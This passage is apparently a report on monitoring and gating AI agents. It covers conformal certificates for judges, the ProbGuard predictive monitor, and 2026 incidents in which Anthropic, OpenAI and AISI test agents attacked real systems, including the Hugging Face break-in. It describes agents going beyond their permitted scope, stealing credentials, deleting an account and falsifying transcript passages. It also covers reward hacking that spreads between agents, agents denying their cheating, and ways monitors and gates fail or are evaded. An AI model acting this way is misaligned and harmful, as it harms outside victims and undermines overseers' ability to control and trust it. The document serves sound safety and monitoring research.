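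Rahman and colleagues solve this by setting a separate threshold for each type of field, but this leaves fewer calibration examples for each threshold. The lowest rate that *n* examples can certify is 1/(*n* + 1). They had between 145 and 531 target fields, depending on the model, which was enough to certify a rate of 1%. For credentials such as passwords, they never had more than 22 examples, and the lowest rate they could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore pooled the rarest types, so the fields an attacker might most want to change have no certificate of their own.

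### Why Ray's judges blocked everything

Ray tried the certificate with 23 judges, including open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier. Each scored 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other, so each threshold was based on about 17 violations.

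At a target of 5%, *k* is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. All 23 gates therefore had to block everything, however good the judge was. The lowest miss rate that 17 examples can certify is 1/18, or 5.6%. Two more examples would have been enough to set a real threshold, although it would have been the lowest of the 19 scores.

At a target of 10%, *k* is 1, and the gate using Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted instructions. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but there were so few examples that the true figure could have been as high as 26.4%.

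The difficulty of the test partly explains these results. The judges saw only the text of each instruction, without the conversation or tool results that preceded it, and some attackers' goals look like ordinary requests out of context. Ray also wrote a set of 60 tool calls whose violations were easier to recognise. With a 10% target on that set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls. A judge can therefore be certified while blocking few permitted calls, but only if it can already distinguish them well from violations.

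### When a block changes what the agent does next

The calculations so far assume that the agent proposes the same actions whatever the gate does. Real agents react to being blocked, so Ray also ran complete episodes. An agent built on an open 7-billion-parameter model did AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office software, with an attacker's instructions planted in the material it read. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

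| | No gate | Gate with 3-billion judge | Gate with 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The gate with the smaller judge prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four in five calls. The harm was clearest on the office tasks, where no attack succeeded in any of the 560 episodes even without a gate. This gate blocked 85% of the calls there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The gate with the larger judge did little harm, but it may not have helped much either, since the fall from 45 attacks to 30 could be chance. The two gates used different thresholds, so the table does not show which judge was better.

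Ray then reran 389 of the episodes with and without each gate, comparing runs with the same task and attack. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent trying something else after an action was blocked, and committing a different violation. For example, an assistant that cannot email a file of customer records to an outsider might paste the records into a calendar invitation. Some of these cases may be noise, though, because the number of successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second, when nothing had changed.

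Ray's logical point holds even if the evidence is thin. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and get identical scores from their judges. After a block, the first gives up, while the second may propose a new violation. A gate that must let no violations through can relax after blocking the first system but has to keep blocking the second. A deployer cannot tell from scores and ungated logs which system it has, so it has to run the agent with the gate on.

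A gate can block fewer permitted proposals at the same risk of a violation if it takes into account what it has already blocked. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, an agent makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, a second. The judge cannot tell second proposals apart, but they are violations 60% of the time if the first proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one. To keep the risk of a violation to 5%, a gate has to block an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per episode if it uses the first score, 0.86 if it uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 if it uses one fixed threshold. To calculate the best gate this way, a deployer would need to know how the agent responds to each block, which Ray did not try to estimate for AgentDojo.

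### Predicting violations

A monitor that judges each action as it comes may intervene too late. A self-driving car can make a collision unavoidable seconds before it happens, and a household robot that leaves a pot on the stove does nothing dangerous at any single moment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the chance of a future violation and intervenes early enough to prevent it.

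An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For the robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state in recorded traces. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that step is 31/184, or about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from now on, and it intervenes if this falls below a threshold *θ*.

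The method has its own statistical bound. Given enough traces, there is a 95% chance that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun calculate that this takes between 185 and 1,016 traces for the driving models. For the household robot, they calculated a stronger version of the bound, which takes between 530 and about 100,000. Their experiments used only 30 traces per model, so the bound does not cover any of their results. It would also be too loose for many purposes, because a true 15% risk of a violation could appear as 5%.

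In seven simulated driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned before every violation. With *θ* at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the average warning time ranged across scenarios from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to help a car, to 15.84 seconds. Raising *θ* to 0.5 brought the false-alarm rate to 75%. At 0.7, warnings came as much as 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

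In the household tests, an agent using GPT-4o-mini and no monitor behaved unsafely in about 41% of runs. When ProbGuard predicted a violation, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt so that the agent could change its plan.

| Response to a predicted violation | *θ* | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
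| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings balanced task completion and safety better than stopping did. They allowed almost as many completed tasks as the most lenient stopping rule, with half as many unsafe runs. But a warning only works if the agent heeds it, which is reasonable to expect of an agent that forgot about the stove but not of one that intends to break the rule.

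ProbGuard also depends on which facts the expert chooses to include. If the states don't record whether there is water in the pot, the chain treats a full pot and a dry one as equally safe. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun note that their bound covers errors from having too few traces but not errors from leaving out an important fact.

### Why a misaligned agent strains the certificate

Conformal certificates and ProbGuard both assume that the agent's future behaviour will resemble the examples. This assumption can fail even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on some AgentDojo tasks, then tested them on others with the same agent and type of attack. The false-alarm rates were between 18.7% and 20.0%. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%.

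The assumption is much less plausible for an agent with its own aims, because the agent chooses which violations to attempt. If a judge misses the 5% of leaks that look most like ordinary business emails, an assistant that is trying to leak data and has some idea of what looks ordinary will tend to choose leaks of that kind. The miss rate could then approach 100%, even though the calibration was done correctly.

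The calibration examples may be biased in the same direction. A deployer who collects violations from past use will get only those that somebody noticed. The unnoticed ones probably look the most innocent, and the procedure needs their low scores to set the threshold low enough. Tests can miss violations too, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave well until the test is over. In both cases the certificate would be arithmetically correct but would describe a different set of violations from the one the gate will face.

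Outsiders can cause a similar shift by altering what the judge reads. If this raises the judge's miss rate, Ray's bound on the risk of an episode rises by that increase multiplied by the number of steps.

Recalibrating on new data helps only if the agent adapts slowly enough. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied predictions that change the behaviour they predict, as when a bank's lending rule affects who later defaults. *L* measures how strongly the data shift when the rule changes. If *L* is 1 or more, no method based on a finite sample can guarantee its target error rate in every such setting and still give a useful answer. A gate could meet its target only by blocking everything, for example. If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so it needs four times as much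 at *L* = 0.5 as at *L* = 0, and 100 times as much at *L* = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro did not study language-model agents, and their method requires the operator to keep collecting data until behaviour settles down. Any new example could be disastrous if the agent seldom breaks the rules but does serious damage when it does.

Another approach limits how far a new agent can depart from one with a good record. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with an agent known to be safe and cap the ratio of the new agent's probability of taking any given action to the safe agent's. If the cap is three, the new agent's violation rate can be at most three times the safe agent's, whatever the new agent's aims. The researchers use data from the safe agent to choose the cap, then discard proposals that would exceed it.

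This can work even if new violations look different from old ones to a judge, but it requires a safe agent to start from, an environment that responds to actions as it did before, and the exact probability that each agent gives to each action. A developer that runs both agents can calculate those probabilities, but a bank or website that receives the agent's requests cannot.

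## What monitors caught and missed in the incidents of 2026

Certificates and benchmarks test monitors on violations that researchers have collected or written. During tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, agents attacked real systems that nobody had meant them to touch. All three organisations published accounts of what their monitors had detected. The organisations had mostly either switched off the monitors that might have stopped the agents or not yet built them.

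### The four Anthropic incidents

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the data. Anthropic had left its usual cyber safeguards off to measure how well a model can hack.

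- Claude Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on PyPI for less than an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it automatically, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in order to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared its target's name in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
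- An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise's machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

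The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to step in, but nobody did. They ended when a session timed out, a server stopped responding, a model stopped on its own or a token budget ran out. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything.

PyPI obstructed the agent more than any other party did. Mythos 5 decided to publish the package at about its 70th action but didn't succeed until around the 1,400th, because it spent most of the run trying to register an account. Like the police site that marked Claude's tip as spam, PyPI didn't need to identify the user as an AI agent to obstruct it.

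The research model stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. But when Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding its target gone. A working exit might therefore have prevented this incident, and probably the one with Opus 4.6, which tried to leave eight times.

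### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within two days of starting, Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The AI agents it used to find relevant transcripts in this first search overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering records for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

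Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that there was no fifth incident resembling the first four. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because transcripts with no sign of internet access never reached the second stage. Finding all four known cases is also limited evidence that the search was thorough, since a search that caught only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four, and the searchers already knew what the four looked like. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases, such as the false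 tip to the Philadelphia police site that Anthropic disclosed in October.

NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its search of old transcripts for cheating. People checked every successful cheat it reports, but its tool may have missed others. NIST therefore presents the figures as a record of what the tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model.

Developers can use a retrospective search to tell victims what happened and to learn what to fix, but it cannot prevent the incidents it finds. In the January incident, more than six months passed before Anthropic knew there was a victim to notify.

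### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic also ran the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth past several monitors, to see which would have intervened.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking monitor | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
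| Offline monitor | Probably missed | Caught, flagging about 50% of actions in the attack | Caught |

Anthropic built the live blocking monitor after the incidents. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, escaping from it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Since Anthropic designed it for failures like these, it would be surprising if it had missed them.

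The cyber classifiers ship with released models to stop customers from using Claude for attacks. In the replays, they raised a flag within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly asked for hacking. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in every run, including many before the model had reached the internet. So they detected hacking, but not when it stopped being authorised. That is enough to stop an ordinary customer's agent, but Anthropic does not use the classifiers in security exercises because they would also stop the legitimate work.

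The auto-mode classifier decides which actions to block in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. After a denial, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code prompts the user. Anthropic counts the research model's incident as a failure of this classifier and suggests that the run looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. The classifier denied 7% of the run's roughly 1,330 actions. If those denials had been randomly distributed, three in a row would have started about once every 2,900 actions, so the user might never have been prompted.

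The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, mainly to look for sabotage. Mythos 5's stated reasoning made the monitor less likely to flag its actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of them with the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. In the research model's case the reasoning helped, since the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the reasoning had not mentioned the harm the model was doing. Two copies of the monitor, one with the reasoning and one without, would have caught all three incidents, though presumably with more false alarms.

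Another Anthropic test supports showing a judge the evidence without the agent's account of it. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result from the PyPI run on its own, they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions.

### What a replay can prove

The denial rates in the table are easy to misread because they come from logs collected without a gate, and, as Ray warns, a block changes what an agent does next. With a gate in place, Mythos 5 would never have proposed many of the actions that make up the 66%. Anthropic resumed a limited number of runs from a denial to see how the agents would respond. Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again, and Anthropic did not test enough to know how often it would eventually have got past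 the gate.

The effect of a single intervention may also fade. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Ending the session, as the live blocking monitor does, avoids this problem.

The replays also used only runs that went wrong, so a monitor that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. Anthropic mentions the classifiers' "high flag rate" in security exercises but gives no false-alarm rate, and three incidents are far too few to estimate a miss rate. A deployer therefore can't use the table to predict how these monitors would perform on its own agents.

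OpenAI's replays have much the same limits. Its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in concludes that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but these classifiers too were reacting to an exercise that consisted of hacking. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's auto-review system, in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also reports that its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert does not stop an agent by itself. Staff had traced a June alert to agents in the same exercise and let the evaluation continue.

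In one experiment, OpenAI put agents under a safeguard from the start. It gave them the same kind of exercise with the standing instructions and harness of Codex, its commercial coding agent, and measured how often they attacked systems outside the exercise. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its level under the plain instructions used to test research models. This evidence is also preliminary, but it is better than a replay. The safeguard works only if the agent follows instructions.

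Misses in a replay are more informative than catches, because a monitor that fails against an agent that isn't trying to evade it will probably do no better against one that is. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to evade the offline monitor, which was not running at the time.

Questioning the agent takes little effort, but the answers were unreliable. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replies that it had authorisation to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. Mythos 5 was less forthcoming, admitting possible harm in 13% of replies, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a separate AISI study of five leading models, all five cheated on security tasks and most would not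 admit it when asked.

### AISI's test on the open internet

In its own incident in July, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

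One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these figures are not rates for independent runs. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. But agents sometimes exceeded those limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task within them.

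The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitor for the agents' actions, and it is now adding one that can block actions outside an exercise's scope.

In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had already refused by the time of the alert. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

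Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents from an outside alignment evaluation probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff. The agents did not access any private data.

### What outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had three people at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program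 scoring their exercise worked so that they could fool it.

The investigation also weakened the assumption that agents' transcripts are accurate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue as of June, contained no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch every listed incident if developers applied it. In the Hugging Face case, however, about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained short passages the agents had falsified. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. Even so, a search or replay that relies only on the transcript will repeat any errors in it. An independent record, such as a network log the agent can't alter, can expose those errors.

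METR acknowledges several limits of its work. OpenAI chose the period under study, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the text mentions any important redactions. There was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

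OpenAI responded to criticism by inviting METR's team back twice and supplying a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. But METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope. METR's findings therefore support OpenAI's account of what the agents did but do not confirm that OpenAI's monitors would have stopped them.

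### How much misbehaviour rates differ

How much a monitor has to catch depends on the agent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

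OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. If a monitor missed 5% of cheating runs whichever model it watched, it would let through about 31 in 1,000 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and fewer than one in 1,000 by GPT-6.2 Astra. If either model can do the deployer's task, switching from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra could reduce undetected cheating more than any plausible improvement in the monitor.

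The tracker's figures cover released models on Gray Swan's own tasks. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and two of Anthropic's four incidents also involved unreleased models or versions.

Rates also vary with the task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly believed that its surroundings were at least partly fake.

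Impossible tasks seem to be a particular hazard. In the exercise behind the Hugging Face attack, there were 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had solved. According to OpenAI, this 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. Checking beforehand that a task has a permitted solution may prevent some violations that a monitor would otherwise have to catch.

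Agents can also copy cheating they see from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even when they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A gate that blocks one agent's violation may therefore also have to hide the attempt from other agents.

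## From an alert to a stop

A monitor that cannot block actions can only alert a person, and the agent keeps working until that person stops it. Whether the alert prevents any harm depends on how soon that happens.

### The timing condition

Let *D* be the time from the first action on the path to a harm until the alert, *J* the time people take to judge the alert and decide what to do, and *S* the time they need to stop the agent. Let *H* be the time from that same first action until nobody can undo the harm. The alert prevents the harm only if

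*D* + *J* + *S* < *H*.

Suppose the email and payments assistant pays a fraudulent invoice. The monitor takes 10 minutes to flag the transfer, the user takes 30 minutes to read the alert and call the bank, and the bank takes 5 minutes to freeze the payment. The total of 45 minutes is soon enough if the bank can recall transfers for six hours. But an email containing personal data reaches its recipient in seconds, so an alert 10 minutes later cannot prevent the leak. A gate can prevent it by holding the email until it has been checked.

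Average response times can be misleading, because a team that usually responds in 45 minutes but takes ten hours at weekends will fail to stop the fraudulent payment on a Saturday.

A deployer can also meet the condition by making *H* longer. Kairos does this by holding effects before releasing them, and a good backup does it by making some damage reversible.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face, by date

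The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an organisation can have several alerts and still stop its agents too late. The agents were taking a hacking exercise called ExploitGym on OpenAI's research systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and the time of the last action at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

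| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages through an internal software service and used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | After an alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding |
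| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and gained wide administrative access in under 13 hours | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut network access |
| 16–17 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping runs at 17:37 |
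| 20–21 July | | OpenAI blocked the exercise, connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and disclosed its part |

### What went wrong at each stage

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to the exercise. They also recognised that the agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff let the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that signs of hacking look normal in a hacking exercise.

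The break-in began two weeks later, so even a slow decision to stop might have come in time. Stopping alone would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI stopped the agents' activity in July and then restarted the evaluations while other weaknesses remained.

On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the service, but made a different error of interpretation by treating this like any other security breach. They closed the known route and removed exposed credentials. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not grasp the significance of the message board, although another team had seen some of the activity in late May. The repair therefore did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart.

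After that, detection failed. OpenAI mentions no alert between 8 July and 19 July. It already used monitors that read agents' reasoning in most of its internal coding work and many of its training runs, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had exposed OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

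Hugging Face had signals from several security systems during the attack, but noze's summary of the company's own timeline says that alerts did not get the priority they needed and nobody connected them soon enough. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted triage with eventually making the connection. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). So many failures give defenders more to notice, but also make it harder to pick out the attempts that succeed. On 11 July alone, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds.

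The evidence that people lacked the authority to stop the run is indirect. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone in either of its accounts who wanted to stop it but didn't have the power to. However, OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and it has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. The rule on restarting may matter just as much, because someone let the evaluations resume on 7 July without a full account of what the agents had been doing.

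The main problem on 19 July was the slow response. Responders began to stop the runs five and a half hours after OpenAI's alert, and most of the serious damage that day happened in between. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

Hugging Face was also slower than the agents. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, about 46 hours after they first ran commands on its machines and well over a day after they had gained wide administrative access. Agents trying to do damage would have had time to do it. The company found no tampering with its public models or packages, but its response speed probably wasn't the reason. The agents were looking for answers to their exercise, and a Hugging Face engineer quoted by Forlini noted that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud provider,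 it asked only for a simulation.

All three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI had weeks of warning but didn't know that Hugging Face would be the victim. Hugging Face could see the harm directly, but only when there were hours left to prevent it. Third parties will often be in Hugging Face's position, since they see an agent only when it reaches their systems.

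### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is now to pause, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it.

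If people keep to both limits, the decision comes within an hour of the monitor's finding. On 19 July the agents began reading the stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so an hour would have left time to stop them. A one-hour response would have been too slow for the malicious package on PyPI, which reached outside systems in less than an hour.

The rule also relies on people answering their pagers. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if they don't, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for anyone. Anthropic's live blocking monitor already works this way. Automatic shutdown cuts *J* to almost nothing, but every false alarm then ends a task. Researchers can rerun an evaluation fairly easily, but the same mistake would do much more harm to a company whose agent runs the payroll.

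### When detection takes months

Quick decisions achieve little if detection is slow. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. But the earliest harm it found was already three months old by then.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a more extreme case, because a single action was enough to cause the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip form on 18 July. Anthropic found the submission about two months later and described it in its October report on unintended model actions. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

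Only a gate on submissions could have prevented the tip. Even an instant alert would have come too late, because *H* was the moment it took to submit a form. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports a similar case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before submission. A developer that wants an agent to practise filling in forms could block the submission itself, so that a lapse by the model has no outside effect.

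Faster detection would still have been useful in Philadelphia, because Anthropic could have told the police the same day and they could have dismissed the tip before anyone acted on it. The website had already marked the tip as spam, though. Anthropic responded to the October findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes this kind of risk but makes the tests less realistic.

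### Ways to stop an agent

Once somebody decides to stop an agent, there are several ways to do it, and different parties control them.

| Measure | Who can take it | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The deployer, or whoever runs the machine | Other agents, and any accounts or programs the agent created |
| Revoke its credentials | The service that issued them or accepts them | Credentials for other services, and any new ones the agent can make |
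| Withdraw access to the model | The developer, if it serves the model | Scripts already running, and the option of switching to another model |
| Cut off hosting or the network connection | The hosting company or the network's owner | Agents and data on other companies' machines |
| Quarantine the affected systems | The owner of those systems | The agent itself, and copies of data held elsewhere |

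Ending a process works well for a single agent that has left nothing behind. The Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, according to METR, so stopping one would have achieved little. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders also had to shut down six workloads that agents had created and remove 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.

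Credentials are harder to deal with because agents can copy them. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board for the other agents. Revoking a credential disables every copy because the service stops accepting it, whereas deleting the post would have left any copies working. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

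Revoking one credential may not be enough if the agent has also stolen the means to make more. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to give themselves administrator access again. No program had to keep running in the meantime. Credentials that expire quickly limit this problem only if the key that signs them is safe. Some of the access tokens that agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year.

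A developer that withdraws a model can stop every agent that depends on it, including agents nobody has found yet. But it has to find all the places where the model is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and OpenAI stopped training and using the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found another version still running and shut it down. OpenAI also encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

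Hugging Face could not have asked for this during the attack because it did not know which model the agents were using. If they had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no developer could have withdrawn it.

A developer's restrictions can also obstruct the people trying to stop an agent. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. It then reconstructed the attack in hours, when this would normally have taken days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders broader access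 to its models.

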